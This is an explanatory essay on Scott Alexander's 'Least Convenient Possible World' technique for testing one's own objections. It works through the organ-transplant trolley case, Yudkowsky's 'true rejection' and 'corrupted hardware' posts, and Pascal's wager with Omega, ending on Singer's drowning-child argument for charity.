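# The Least Convenient Possible World: answering thought experiments in their hardest form

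## The 2009 post and the rule it proposes

The least convenient possible world is a technique for testing one's own objections to an argument. Someone who wants to reject an argument because of a fact about the world imagines that this fact, and any other that would let them avoid the argument, is false. They then see whether they still reject it. The essayist Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, proposed the technique in *The Least Convenient Possible World*, posted on 14 March 2009 on LessWrong, a forum on how to reason and decide well. LessWrong's page on *Steelmanning*, a related idea, lists the post with 320 points and 204 comments.

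A thought experiment is an imagined situation that someone describes to find out what a principle implies or what a person really thinks. Its author stipulates some of the facts, and the reader is meant to accept them however unlikely they are. In the best-known trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The trolley has no brakes and the bystander has no time to shout a warning, so the only choice left is between one death and five.

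No author can specify everything, though. Readers assume that the facts a story leaves out are as they ordinarily are, and an ingenious reader can often find one that removes the hard choice. Such facts are usually contingent, meaning that they are true but could have been false. Philosophers call a complete way that things could have been a "possible world", and the least convenient one for an objector is the world in which all the contingent facts go against the objection.

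### The doctor, the traveller and the friend

Alexander's post was prompted by one from the day before, in which a LessWrong user, John Maxwell, asked how far an ordinary person would go to rescue ten others from a tyrant. This reminded Alexander of a question he had once put to some friends. A doctor in a small rural hospital has ten patients, each dying for lack of a different organ. A traveller walks in, apparently healthy, and mentions that he has no family and that no one knows he is there. Would it be moral for the doctor to kill him and use his organs to save all ten patients?

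The traveller is lonely so that he leaves no grieving relatives and nobody will come looking for him. But the story doesn't mention tissue types, and one friend answered that the doctor should not kill the traveller because his organs would not be compatible with the patients. Alexander agreed that this was biologically accurate and technically correct. He also thought the friend had "completely missed the point", since the answer let him avoid judging whether one may kill one person to save ten.

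So Alexander amended the question. Suppose that everyone were genetically compatible with everyone else: what would you do then? The friend "mumbled something about counterfactuals and refused to answer". (A counterfactual is a claim about how things would be if the facts were different.)

If incompatibility had been the friend's only reason, he could easily have answered the amended question by saying that he would kill the traveller. His reluctance suggests that he had another reason, probably a moral one, which he had not stated and perhaps had not noticed. This is weak evidence, because people also decline hypothetical questions they find silly or tiresome, and Alexander had only this one conversation to go on. He applied the lesson mainly to himself, resolving always to ask himself the amended question, because sometimes he could discover his motives only by considering the inconvenient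 world.

Alexander then applied the question to Pascal's wager (the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite), to the claim that atheists would be happier with a religion, and to the argument for giving almost everything to charity. In each case, a character named Omega rules out the easy objection by stating a fact. LessWrong contributors describe Omega as a hypothetical superintelligent being, most familiar from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which it predicts a person's choice and sets the prizes based on that prediction before the person chooses. Alexander's examples don't need the predictions. They need only an Omega that is always right and completely trustworthy, so that whatever it announces can be treated as a stipulation.

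### Two permitted replies

Alexander ended the post by recommending that people limit their replies to two forms. The first is "I completely reject the entire basis of your argument." In the second, the speaker accepts the basis of the argument but adds that it doesn't apply to the real world because of some contingent fact X. He ruled out citing X and stopping there, which leaves the speaker "too much wiggle room".

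The second reply and the forbidden one can rest on the same true fact, X, but someone who gives the second reply also asserts a conditional: if X were false, I would accept your conclusion. Someone who gives the first reply denies that conditional, because they would reject the conclusion with or without X. A person who merely cites X does neither, so nobody, including the speaker, can tell what they would do if X turned out to be false.

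Alexander illustrated the difference with charity. Maxwell had raised the utilitarian argument for donating nearly everything one has. (Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone affected.) Some readers had replied that aid to poor African countries props up dictators. In the second form, the objector accepts that they ought to give away almost all their money, and objects only that corrupt rulers might get it. The obvious next step is to look for a poor country without corrupt rulers, and Alexander suggested Ghana and Botswana. He would also have accepted a gift to a cause that warlords couldn't reach, such as the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI.

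The bare version, "Nope, corrupt dictators might get it", creates no such job, and the speaker may then buy a new television. Alexander did not object to the television if the person really wants it. Someone who believes they owe strangers nothing can say so, in the first form, and buy it with a clear conscience. The person who loses out is one whom the argument would have convinced, but who never found out because they thought of the dictators first.

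The pair of replies leaves out people who are undecided about the basis of the argument, or who accept only part of it, such as a duty to give a tenth of their income but not all of it. The rule can still cover these people if they say which part they accept and which fact stands in the way of that part. It does not allow anyone to offer a fact in place of a position.

### Why a correct answer might not be enough

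Alexander himself raised the objection that relying on convenient facts seems a minor fault at worst. If the answer is right and a sound method leads to it, perhaps it shouldn't matter that something else convinced the speaker. The objection has some force, because mathematicians accept a valid proof without asking why its author first believed the theorem, and the friend's point about organs would have been just as true if he had cared deeply about it.

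Alexander had three answers, and he called the first two easy. One is that the habit saves embarrassment later. An atheist who explains that rationality meets the human need for religion better than God does will be embarrassed if a scientist finds that only religion meets that need. Avoiding embarrassment is a minor benefit, but the example also makes a more important point. If the atheist loses the stated reason and carries on exactly as before, the atheist's position did not depend on that reason.

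The real answer also teaches a person something about themselves. The friend avoided a distasteful judgment and learned nothing about morality, whereas Alexander said that refusing the easy way out helped him develop what he called "precedent-utilitarianism". One reader added in the comments that people who expect a fact to get them out of a hard choice have a motive to believe it, and that they lose that motive once they have to face the choice anyway.

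Alexander gave most weight to his last answer, that the true reason "seriously influences where you go next". He granted that the objector's fact is correct and that it settles the immediate question, such as whether to send money to a particular regime. But the objector then wrongly treats the wider question of what to do with the money as settled too.

The strength of this last answer depends on which fact the objection cites. Corruption varies by country and decade, so a donor who has named it as the only obstacle can look for places where there is less of it. But no doctor is waiting for a tissue-compatible traveller, and the friend would have acted the same the next day whatever he had replied. In the transplant case, the argument for the rule therefore has to rest almost entirely on self-knowledge.

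### True rejections

Alexander opened the post with a reference to *Is That Your True Rejection?*, an essay that LessWrong's founder, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, had published on 6 December 2008. Yudkowsky wrote that when strangers rejected his views on superintelligent machines and someone asked why, they often replied that he had no PhD. He doubted that this was the real reason, since nobody brought it up when he wrote about human rationality. If he got a PhD, he expected the same people to ask for tenure at a major university instead.

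His explanation was that people first reject the idea, at the speed of perception, because it resembles science fiction or an end-of-the-world cult. They then look for a justification and stop at the first thing that sounds like one. By the "true" reason he meant "whichever causes were decisive as a matter of historical fact" at the moment of rejection, not the best available reason.

Yudkowsky's main example was Eric Drexler, whose critics told him to supply technical details for his vision of nanotechnology or come back with a PhD. Drexler spent six years writing up the details and earned a PhD under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. As far as Yudkowsky had heard, the critics did not change their minds. If so, the example shows how much time someone can lose by taking a false rejection at face value. Yudkowsky also warned young businesses that an investor who turns them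 down over slow sales growth may turn them down again when sales pick up.

Alexander's question is a much easier way to run Drexler's experiment, because the objector only has to imagine the obstacle gone and see what objections remain, rather than wait six years for it to be removed. This changes the meaning of "true rejection". A thought experiment can't recover what originally caused a snap judgment. It can only test whether the objector's view depends on a reason now, so the true rejection becomes the reason whose removal would change the objector's mind.

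Even that test can mislead if it is applied to one reason at a time. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a person may have more than one true objection. Suppose a man refuses to donate both because he thinks the rulers will steal the money and because he thinks he owes strangers nothing. He would still refuse if the rulers were honest, even though his concern about theft was sincere. The least convenient world partly solves this problem by removing all the contingent reasons at once and leaving whatever doesn't depend on them, but it cannot show that the reasons it removed were excuses.

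Yudkowsky meant people to ask the question mainly of themselves. He observed that conversations quickly deteriorate when one person starts to psychoanalyse the other in public. He thought it fair to ask someone openly whether an objection really came from an intuition or from the outlook of their profession, but better to let them consider privately whether it came from something embarrassing, such as pride or the fear that an old mistake would come to light.

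### The difference from steelmanning

The post opens with an epigraph from the blog Black Belt Bayesian. According to the epigraph, people who want to produce truth, and not just be on the right side of a dispute, should fix their opponents' arguments for them. To win, they must fight both the original argument, described as a creature, and "the most horrible thing that can be constructed from its corpse". Zack M. Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, credits the lines to Steven Kaas, who wrote them in 2008, and notes that Kaas did not use the word "steelmanning".

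His advice came to be called steelmanning, which means building the strongest version of an argument before answering it, the reverse of attacking a straw man. In *Better Disagreement*, Luke Muehlhauser (2011) presented a ranking of forms of disagreement by the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, which runs from name-calling up to refuting someone's central point. Muehlhauser credited Black Belt Bayesian with adding a new top level, Kaas's advice to improve the argument first, and referred readers to Alexander's post next to it. His example of this level was the atheist philosopher Erik Wielenberg, who repaired the central argument for atheism in Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion* and then showed that even the repaired argument fails.

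Alexander's rule overlaps with steelmanning. When he stipulated that all the organs would match, he fixed a flaw in his own thought experiment, and a friend could have steelmanned it by making the same repair. But Wielenberg repaired Dawkins's argument to judge the argument itself, while Alexander wanted the repair to show whether the objection still held and, if not, whether the objector had another. Someone can steelman an opponent's argument very well without learning why they themselves disagree with it.

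The difference also means that the usual complaint about steelmanning does not apply to the rule. Rob Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, argued that people who improve an opponent's argument tend to lose track of what the opponent believes. He quoted Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who found that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Bensinger preferred that people learn to state each other's views as clearly and persuasively as their holders would. Davis replied that people learn from a flawed criticism by fixing it before they answer it, much as programmers accept a colleague's suggestion with changes of their own. Whichever of them is right, an objector who tests their own objection is not speaking for anyone else and so cannot misrepresent another person's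 views.

### The wiki's two definitions

LessWrong's wiki soon had an entry on the technique. By 7 April 2009, an editor had asked on its discussion page for a simple example and warned that political issues and technical debates would probably make poor ones. In an early version, LessWrong editors told readers who dispute a general argument to assume that all the specific details favour it. If the resulting world is "so unlikely as to be all but impossible", they added, readers should accept that the argument is valid but dispute that it applies to the real world.

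This is close to Alexander's second permitted reply, with two differences. Alexander let people cite any contingent fact, even one as ordinary as a corrupt government, and set no threshold of improbability. He also left the first reply available. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill the traveller even when every organ matches has no reason to accept the argument just because matching organs are extremely rare.

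A later editor rewrote the entry and dropped the instruction. In the surviving version, LessWrong's *Least convenient possible world*, the reader imagines a world "where every circumstance is colluding against your objections and counterarguments", which is supposed to ensure that the objections are strong enough and unlikely to be rationalizations. The rewrite removed the mistake about validity, but it also removed the step that returns the reader to the real world. By this definition, an objection that rests on a contingent fact fails the test. Alexander would have let it stand, provided that the objector admitted what would follow if the fact were different. For example, a donor who has searched and found no honest channel for the money has a good reason to keep it for as long as that remains true.

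## The transplant case: what is left when every practical objection is removed

Alexander's traveller goes back to a puzzle that the British philosopher Philippa Foot raised in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Most people think doctors who can save either one patient or several should save the larger number. Foot asked why people do not also think it right to kill someone for cancer research or for spare parts. She contrasted these killings with the case of a runaway tram, whose driver most people think should steer towards one man rather than five.

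Foot's explanation was that duties not to harm people are generally stronger than duties to help them. The driver will kill somebody whichever way he steers, so he should kill as few as he can. A doctor who leaves a healthy man alone kills nobody. He fails to help his patients, but he could help them only by breaking the stronger duty not to harm.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the transplant case its familiar form in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976) and returned to it in *The Trolley Problem* (1985). The later paper replaces the trolley's driver with a bystander at a switch. A bystander who walks away kills nobody, so Foot's explanation implies that he should not divert the trolley, yet most people think he may. Thomson asked why he may kill one person to save five when a surgeon may not.

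Thomson took it for granted that the surgeon may not kill one person to save five. Stoner and Swartwood (2025), in *In Defense of the Trolley Method*, interpret the case as aimed at readers who had concluded from the trolley that the lives of the many outweigh the life of one, and whom she expected to recoil from the surgeon and give up that belief. Alexander put the same case to his friends as an open question.

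Thomson had already closed the loophole that Alexander's friend found. In the 1985 version, which Futility Closet's *The Greater Good* (2011) reproduces, the surgeon is so good that the organs "always take", and the young man has exactly the right blood type. One commenter on Alexander's post was surprised that nobody else thought of asking the traveller. Thomson's surgeon does ask the young man, but he declines, so asking changes little. Later authors closed other loopholes. Crooked Timber's *Counterintuitive intuitions* quotes a version by the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in which there is no other way to save the patients, and adds that the source of the organs will stay secret.

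### Drawing lots

Alexander's version allowed more alternatives to killing the traveller. One commenter replied that anyone willing to kill him should long ago have had the ten patients agree to draw lots, with the loser's organs going to the other nine. Alexander endorsed this solution, though he did not want the thread to turn into a discussion of trolley problems.

The lottery works because each of the ten patients lacks a different organ. The loser's one failing organ is therefore the only one that none of the other nine needs. Counting the traveller, eleven lives are at stake:

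| What happens | Each patient's chance of living | The traveller's chance of living | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The doctor kills the traveller | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| The ten patients draw lots | 9/10 | 1 | 10 |
| All eleven draw lots | 10/11 | 10/11 | 10 |

Ten people survive in each of the last three rows, so someone who only counts survivors has no reason to prefer one. The rows differ in who bears the risk. If the patients draw lots among themselves, each accepts a one-in-ten chance of death, and the traveller faces no risk. The patients have good reason to agree, since they will all die otherwise.

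The last row is a small version of a scheme that *The Survival Lottery*, by the philosopher John Harris, discussed in 1975. Two dying patients, Y and Z, object to being left to die when one healthy person's organs could save them both. The scheme gives everyone in society a number, and a draw decides who must give up their organs. A commenter on Alexander's post imagined a monthly national draw and predicted an epidemic of obesity and alcoholism, as people tried to make their organs undesirable. Another answered that the authorities could remove this incentive by killing whoever lost the draw, even if the organs were useless.

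A fair lottery is less attractive in Thomson's 1985 version, where two patients need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. If the heart patient loses the draw, two lungs and two kidneys go to the other four, and five people survive, including the young man. If a kidney patient loses, the other kidney patient still has no kidney, and only four survive. A surgeon who wanted the most survivors would have to pick the heart patient. One commenter argued that, in general, a utilitarian doctor has to choose the patient whose death would do the most good, which again singles someone out.

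Commenters soon repaired Alexander's version too. One stipulated that only the traveller has a blood type compatible with all ten patients. Another suggested waiting for the first patient to die and using that patient's organs, which would also leave ten survivors, without killing anyone. The reply was that the patients are not compatible with one another. After these repairs, only the first two rows of the table remain.

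### When a repair changes the question

One commenter thought the repair was fair but denied that the lottery had been a complete evasion. Unlike the friend's remark about tissue types, the lottery proposal implied a moral principle, that it is better to sacrifice someone already in danger than an uninvolved stranger. A strict utilitarian would reject that principle, since one person dies either way.

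The two repairs therefore have different effects on the moral question. Nobody thinks that killing a man is wrong because his kidneys don't match, so stipulating that they do match removes a distraction and leaves the question as it was. Stipulating that the lottery is impossible removes an option that many people would consider morally better. That stipulation is still legitimate, because people can't always find a fair way to share a danger. But the person who proposed the lottery has already answered the moral question of how people who need organs should share the risk, and now faces a different one, whether those people may kill an outsider if they can't share it.

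A repair to the thought experiment replaces the question when it removes what the objector thinks makes the act wrong. Suppose someone objects that the traveller has not agreed to die. If the questioner stipulates that he has, the question becomes whether a doctor may help a volunteer give up his life. Someone could answer yes and still think the original killing was murder.

To avoid this mistake, one commenter suggested that the questioner accept the objection and ask what would have to change for the objector to find the killing acceptable. If the objector says the organs would have to be compatible, he has committed himself to accepting the killing when they are. He might instead say that the traveller would have to consent, in which case the lack of consent is his reason for objecting. Because the objector chooses which fact to change, the questioner is less likely to stipulate away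 his actual concern.

*What a way to go*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, changes how the passerby dies. In one world, five patients die for lack of organs while the passerby lives happily. In the other, his head falls off by pure chance as he walks past the doctor, and his organs can save the five. Someone who prefers the second world accepts that five lives outweigh one when nobody kills anyone, so their objection to the surgeon must be to the killing. The post counts this against them because it considers the difference between killing and chance irrelevant, but Foot's explanation depends entirely on that difference. The comparison therefore identifies the disagreement without settling it.

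### Precedent-utilitarianism when nobody finds out

Alexander did not define "precedent-utilitarianism" in the post. One commenter took it to mean a utilitarianism that looks at long-term effects and incentives. *Unconvinced on doctor/organ argument* (johnstewart, 2012), a post on the utilitarian forum Felicifia, quotes a fuller argument from Alexander's *Consequentialism FAQ*. Consequentialism, of which utilitarianism is the best-known form, judges acts only by their consequences. Alexander wrote that a simple rule against killing is useful because people treat it as sacrosanct. He argued that a more complicated rule with exceptions might be more flexible, but would make immoral people or governments more likely to see murder as an option.

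johnstewart called this answer "weasly" and wanted a judgment on the hypothetical facts. If those facts include perfect secrecy, no government learns that the rule has an exception. The precedent can then affect only the doctor. Another member of the forum, Ryan Carey, listed some of the remaining effects, such as a bad mental habit and a lifetime of hiding the truth from people. He then removed those as well. If the surgeon were going to die immediately afterwards and could not be caught, Carey thought that he should operate, "but this is a fantasy."

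Carey's answer follows Alexander's rule exactly, and it shows that precedent-utilitarianism does not prohibit the killing itself. Under this view, a doctor in any realistic hospital has good reasons to leave the traveller alone, but loses one of them each time somebody removes a consequence from the case.

*Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, a LessWrong post from September 2011, tried to show that the argument about scaring patients away from hospitals still holds when the killing is secret. It relied on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if deciding for every case in which its way of reasoning is used or predicted. A doctor should therefore ask what would happen if everyone at least as smart as the doctor could deduce that the doctor would kill in such a situation. Those people would avoid hospitals run by doctors who reason that way, even if no killing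 ever came to light.

This makes the argument stronger, though it depends on patients being able to work out how their doctors reason. Most patients can't, and they judge hospitals by what they hear about them. According to a footnote, the post also had no answer for a less convenient world in which people don't mind knowing that doctors might kill them, so long as this saves the most lives.

A commenter on the 2011 post proposed a version that did not depend on hospitals. In it, the government uses genetic records to find people whose organs could each save at least five others, and the police openly kill the people it finds. Nobody has a new reason to avoid the doctor, but the proposal is about as repellent as before. Other readers replied that such a law would give the state a terrible power, and that people would avoid genetic tests or damage their own organs. Someone then proposed an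 incorruptible and infallible machine to do the killing, and readers found more bad consequences. Eventually one of them said that people deeply value autonomy, and another approved because this seemed "much closer to a true objection."

It is suspicious that so many people found a new bad consequence each time an old one was ruled out. But some of the consequences were real, and a consequentialist should expect a policy of killing citizens to have many bad effects. One reader did give a definite answer: he would vote for the policy if people could learn to judge such risks correctly. Otherwise, he thought fear of it might outweigh its benefits, even if everyone's life was at least twice as likely to be saved as taken.

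### Yudkowsky's corrupted hardware

Utilitarians who accept every stipulation usually conclude that the surgeon should kill. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, posted on 14 October 2008, five months before Alexander's post, Yudkowsky suggested a reason to stop short of that conclusion. Thomson's surgeon knows for certain that killing is the only way to save the patients and that it will work. Yudkowsky doubted that a human being could ever know this for certain.

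Yudkowsky's main example was political power. Revolutionaries sincerely believe they are seizing power for everyone's good, and then they abuse it. He thought evolution had produced this pattern, because ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants. If so, the feeling that seizing power would benefit the tribe is poor evidence that it would. He compared such a mind to a computer running on corrupted hardware. Since people can't inspect the fault while they are deciding, he recommended flat rules, such as not murdering even when it seems to be for the good of the tribe.

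Yudkowsky then wrote a reply for someone facing a philosopher's version of the trolley problem. The speaker says, "I can't occupy the epistemic state you want me to imagine". The speaker adds that it would be right to kill one to save five in a society of artificial intelligences that power could not corrupt, but that this conclusion does not extend to human beings.

This resembles Alexander's second permitted reply, with the unreliability of human judgment as the contingent fact. Unusually, that fact concerns the speaker, so a questioner who stipulates a perfectly reliable doctor is asking about someone else. One commenter on Alexander's post made the same complaint. He did not trust what he would become if he killed a person, so he argued that the inconvenient world contained only a variant of him, whose reactions he could predict but not really access.

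Ordinary fallibility is not enough to support the argument, at least if the doctor counts only the people in the hospital. Suppose that a doctor who feels certain is right with probability *p*, and that nobody survives when the doctor is wrong. Killing the traveller then leaves 10*p* survivors on average, and sparing him leaves one, so killing leaves more survivors on average whenever *p* is more than one in ten. A defender of the rule has to show that such certainty is almost always mistaken, or count the harm done elsewhere by people who allow themselves exceptions.

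Both claims are plausible when applied to seizing power, where the person deciding stands to gain. They are less obviously true of the surgeon, who takes a great risk for other people's benefit. Yudkowsky's evolutionary explanation covers acts that seem generous but serve the person who performs them, and the transplant is not clearly such an act.

He did not accept the reply himself, saying it "seems like a dodge" because people do face such choices. Every legal system, for example, implicitly accepts jailing some number of innocent people in order to catch the guilty. He kept the rule against murder as a guide for humans, but thought it was ultimately justified by its consequences. He too would call the killing right in the least convenient world for his rule, where the judgment is sound and there is no third option.

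### Whether judgments about strange cases carry over

Other critics accept that people can imagine the surgeon's situation but doubt that the resulting verdict is useful for judging other cases. In *Internal and External Validity in Thought Experiments*, James Wilson (2016) borrowed a distinction from the design of scientific experiments. A trial has internal validity if its conclusions are correct for the people in it, and external validity if they also hold for other people and places. Wilson argued that a thought experiment can have internal validity but lack external validity, because a consideration that settles a simple imaginary case may matter less, or differently, in a complicated real one.

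The political philosopher Henry Shue made a related complaint about the ticking bomb, a case in which torturing a prisoner is the only way to find a bomb before it kills many people. In *Torture* (1978) he warned that "artificial cases make bad ethics". He later explained that such cases include helpful features that are rare in reality, such as certainty that the police hold the right man and that he will talk in time, and leave out ugly ones, such as the institution that must train torturers and keep them ready. Legal torture would require that institution, so a verdict on an imaginary case without it cannot support legalizing torture.

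Stoner and Swartwood agree that people have misused the ticking bomb case in this way, which they call "a gross abuse." But they defend unrealistic cases in general against the philosopher Guy Crain, who had objected that real decisions are uncertain and rarely come with a list of options. In their view, philosophers use such cases to test particular beliefs, and people then apply the improved beliefs to real decisions. Doctors similarly use the results of controlled trials that look nothing like their conversations with patients.

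They add that extreme cases can correct mistakes about ordinary ones. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens an empty one, and the contestant may switch to the third. Many people wrongly think that switching makes no difference. If there are a hundred doors and the host opens ninety-eight empty ones, the contestant should obviously switch, and the same reasoning applies to three doors.

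This defence works for the transplant case as Thomson used it. A single clear counterexample, however rare, refutes the belief that killing one to save five is always permissible. The defence gives much less support for concluding from Alexander's repaired version that doctors may sometimes kill, since real hospitals would have to act on that conclusion without the repairs. The analogy with Monty Hall is also imperfect, because anyone can check the hundred-door answer by calculation, but nobody has an independent way to check a moral verdict about the surgeon.

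Stoner and Swartwood concede that a case fails if readers can't imagine what it stipulates. They have also seen students fill the gaps in one another's cases with details from their own lives, and sometimes reach the opposite of the intended verdict. How often readers really accept the stipulations is a question for psychologists.

### Whether people accept the stipulations

Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) doubted that psychologists can learn much from trolley problems about moral judgment in other situations. They observed that people find the problems amusing rather than sobering, and argued that the problems do not trigger the same mental processes as other moral situations. If they are right, a quick answer about the traveller may be a poor guide to what the same person would do in a hospital.

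Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto's *What Dilemma?* (2013) provides the best evidence for Alexander's suspicion that practical objections can be rationalizations. Liu and Ditto asked people whether various acts were wrong regardless of their consequences, and what consequences they expected. In both imaginary dilemmas and real controversies such as capital punishment, people who thought an act inherently wrong also expected it to do less good and more harm. Either belief could have caused the other, so in a further study Liu and Ditto gave participants essays about whether capital punishment is right or wrong in itself. The essays contained no information about its effects, but they changed what readers believed about its harms and benefits.

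The experiment shows that moral disapproval can produce practical beliefs, but not that people are insincere when they state them. Someone who says the transplant would fail may have come to believe it.

*The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, by Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015), provides evidence for a more charitable view. It re-examines a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt about a brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and suffer no harm. Many people condemn the pair but run out of reasons when an interviewer reminds them of these facts, and Haidt concluded that the condemnation came from feeling. Across three studies, however, participants tended not to believe that the act was harmless. Once the researchers accounted for these doubts and for participants' other moral reasons, they found that almost nobody condemned the act without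 a reason.

A person who keeps returning to practical risks may therefore still believe in them, even though the thought experiment rules them out. Körner, Joffe and Deutsch (2019), in *When Skeptical, Stick With the Norm*, found that people were more likely to side with the moral rule, and against the sacrifice, when a dilemma seemed implausible. Some people may refuse to kill the traveller because they expect the operation to go wrong.

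These findings are consistent with Liu and Ditto's, because disapproving of an act may make it hard to believe that the act is harmless. In the transplant case, objectors can check whether this has happened to them by imagining that the traveller has just died of a stroke in the waiting room. If they would now let the surgeon use his organs without worrying about compatibility, then compatibility was not their reason for sparing him.

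## Pascal's wager, religious happiness and charity: when Omega settles the facts

Readers of the transplant case could doubt that the operation would work. Alexander's other three examples leave less room for doubt, because Omega, who is always right, states the facts.

The oldest of the three comes from the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that an unbeliever should bet on God. His argument requires only some chance that God exists and a reward that never ends, not evidence that God exists. *Pascal's Wager* (Wollen, 2022) uses the example of Jenny, an atheist who is 97% sure there is no God. If she is right, living as an atheist gains her something finite, such as the hours she doesn't spend praying, but if she is wrong, she misses an eternity with God.

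| | God exists | There is no God |
|---|---|---|
| Jenny bets on God | Infinite reward | Small finite loss |
| Jenny bets against God | No reward | Small finite gain |

To compare the two bets, Jenny multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up each row. Three percent of an infinite reward is still infinite, so the top row's total is infinite and the bottom row's is finite. The answer would be the same if she were 99.9999% sure that there is no God. Since few people can believe at will, the practical conclusion is that she should join a religion and try to develop belief.

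### A god who rewards honest atheists

Alexander wrote that most atheists quickly think of the same reply, that God might value intellectual integrity so much that he rewards honest atheists and punishes anyone who takes up a religion for personal gain. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly describes a hypothetical "God of Atheism" who has hidden to test sceptics. It also notes that many religions promise eternal bliss to their followers, and that some threaten everyone else.

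The atheist's reply adds a column to the table for a god who gives atheists the infinite reward. Both bets then have infinite expected value, so the calculation no longer favours either. But Wollen discusses a version of the wager that avoids this tie by having people choose the religion they think most likely to bring them eternal joy. If Jenny thinks the Catholic God is ten times as probable as the god of honest atheists, she should still become a Catholic. The reply therefore works only if a god who rewards atheists is at least as likely as any god who rewards believers.

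Alexander had Omega rule out the god of honest atheists. Omega announces that God "definitely doesn't value intellectual integrity that much", and that either there is no God or Catholicism is true in every detail. An atheist who still refuses to become a Catholic must have had another reason. Alexander suggested that the real reason might be a belief that it is wrong to give up one's integrity on the off chance that God is playing "a perverted game of blind poker".

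### How much Omega's word proves

One commenter objected that this was no longer Pascal's wager. Picking out Catholicism from all the equally complicated stories about God would take a great deal of evidence, so anyone who trusts Omega has just received that evidence, whereas Pascal's argument was for people who had none. If the commenter is right, Alexander has replaced the question, much as someone would by adding to the transplant case that the traveller consents to die.

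Whether he is right depends on how Omega came to mention Catholicism. Suppose a reader starts out assigning a probability of 50% to no God existing, 0.1% to Catholicism and 49.9% to all other gods combined.

| | Before Omega speaks | If Omega only rules out the other gods | If Omega picks a religion to name |
|---|---|---|---|
| No God | 50% | 99.8% | 33.3% |
| Catholicism | 0.1% | 0.2% | 66.7% |
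| Other gods | 49.9% | 0% | 0% |

In the middle column, someone has asked Omega whether the truth is either atheism or Catholicism, and Omega has said yes. Omega would have said yes whichever of the two was true, so the answer gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Catholicism rises to 0.1 ÷ 50.1, or about 0.2%, only because the answer rules out the other gods. Atheism is still 500 times as likely. Another commenter said that he would "definitely and swiftly become an atheist", because Catholicism was so much less probable to begin with. He was right about the probabilities, but Pascal's argument doesn't require a high probability, since 0.2% of an infinite reward is as large as 3% of it.

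In the last column, Omega chooses which religion to name in the statement "either there is no God or this religion is right." Suppose there are a thousand candidates, and Omega picks at random among those that make the statement true. If there is no God, all of them do, so Omega names Catholicism one time in a thousand. If Catholicism is true, Omega can name only Catholicism. Atheism now has a weight of 50% × 1/1000 = 0.05%, and Catholicism has a weight of 0.1% × 1 = 0.1%, so Catholicism is twice as likely as atheism. The host's choice of door in the Monty Hall problem is also informative, because he knows where the prize is.

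The commenter's objection therefore works only if Omega picks the religion, rather than answering a question. Alexander didn't say which he had in mind, but he needed only an Omega that answers a question. Someone posing the thought experiment can avoid the difficulty by stipulating the probabilities without Omega.

Several commenters argued instead that Catholic doctrine contradicts itself, in which case Omega has told them that there is no God. If they are right, no stipulation can answer them, because a contradiction isn't true in any possible world, however inconvenient. But they would have to be completely certain, because even a one-in-a-million chance that they are mistaken, multiplied by an infinite reward, is still infinite. One of them seems to have taken this possibility seriously. He imagined having to decide whether there was no God or logic was wrong, and admitted that he was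 tempted to convert.

### Answers that survive the stipulation

Some objections to the wager don't depend on which gods there might be. One is that nothing has infinite value. With a finite reward, the probabilities matter again, and at a probability of 0.2%, heaven would have to be worth about 500 times what Jenny gives up by living as a Catholic. A commenter instead gave an infinitely rewarding God a probability of exactly zero, and pointed out that this need not mean such a God is impossible. If someone picks a point at random on a line, each point has a probability of zero, yet one of them is picked.

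Other people refuse to let a reward decide what they believe. One commenter said he could not honestly worship a God who gave people the ability to reason and then rewarded them for not using it. Alexander suspected this motive, and Omega's announcement does not affect it.

Wollen attacks the wager with an inconvenient world. In it, Lenny grew up in a cult whose deity, Lord Dum Dum, demands that his followers give up critical thinking forever. Lenny gives the cult a 3% chance of being true, which is more than he gives any other religion that promises eternal joy. By the wager's reasoning, he should join, and once he does, he can never reconsider.

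Wollen then adds details to the case to rule out objections. If someone replies that nobody can stay irrational for long, he stipulates that Lord Dum Dum forgives accidental lapses. If someone replies that Lenny should value being free to change religions, he stipulates that Lenny knows almost nothing about the others. "It's my thought experiment, after all," he writes, "so I can stipulate what I want." Joining the cult still seems absurd to him, which gives him some reason to think the wager goes wrong somewhere. He admits that arguments of this kind rarely identify the mistake, and that the conclusion had begun to seem slightly less absurd by the time he finished the paper.

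### The God-shaped hole

Some Christians say that every atheist has a God-shaped hole, an unmet spiritual need. Commenters on an earlier LessWrong post accepted that people need purpose or a connection to something greater, but thought science and rationality could meet this need better than God. Alexander found it suspiciously lucky that evolution would have given rationalists a need that rationality meets best, though he allowed that it might be true. In his inconvenient world, Omega says that only religion fills the hole and that people without a religion will be less happy than they could be. The atheist must then either join a religion or admit to not wanting to believe something unless it is true, even if believing it would make them happier.

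One commenter chose truth, adding that false beliefs made him miserable anyway. He noticed that this was a convenient fact and said he had assumed it away before answering. Alexander could have made the choice harder by having Omega tell atheists they would be wretched until they died. In his version they miss only the best possible life, which many people would give up for honesty.

### Charity X and GiveWell

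The argument for giving away nearly everything usually starts with a case from the philosopher Peter Singer, which Alexander retold in *Book Review*, a 2022 post on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten. In it, you see a child drowning in a river on your way to work. You could easily save the child, but the muddy water would ruin your expensive suit. If you should jump in anyway, you seem to have a duty to save a child's life even when it costs you money, and a donation could save a child in a poor country.

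The same reasoning applies to the next donation, because another child is in danger after the first is safe. It stops applying only when giving more would mean sacrificing something comparable to a child's life, and by then the donor has given away most of their money.

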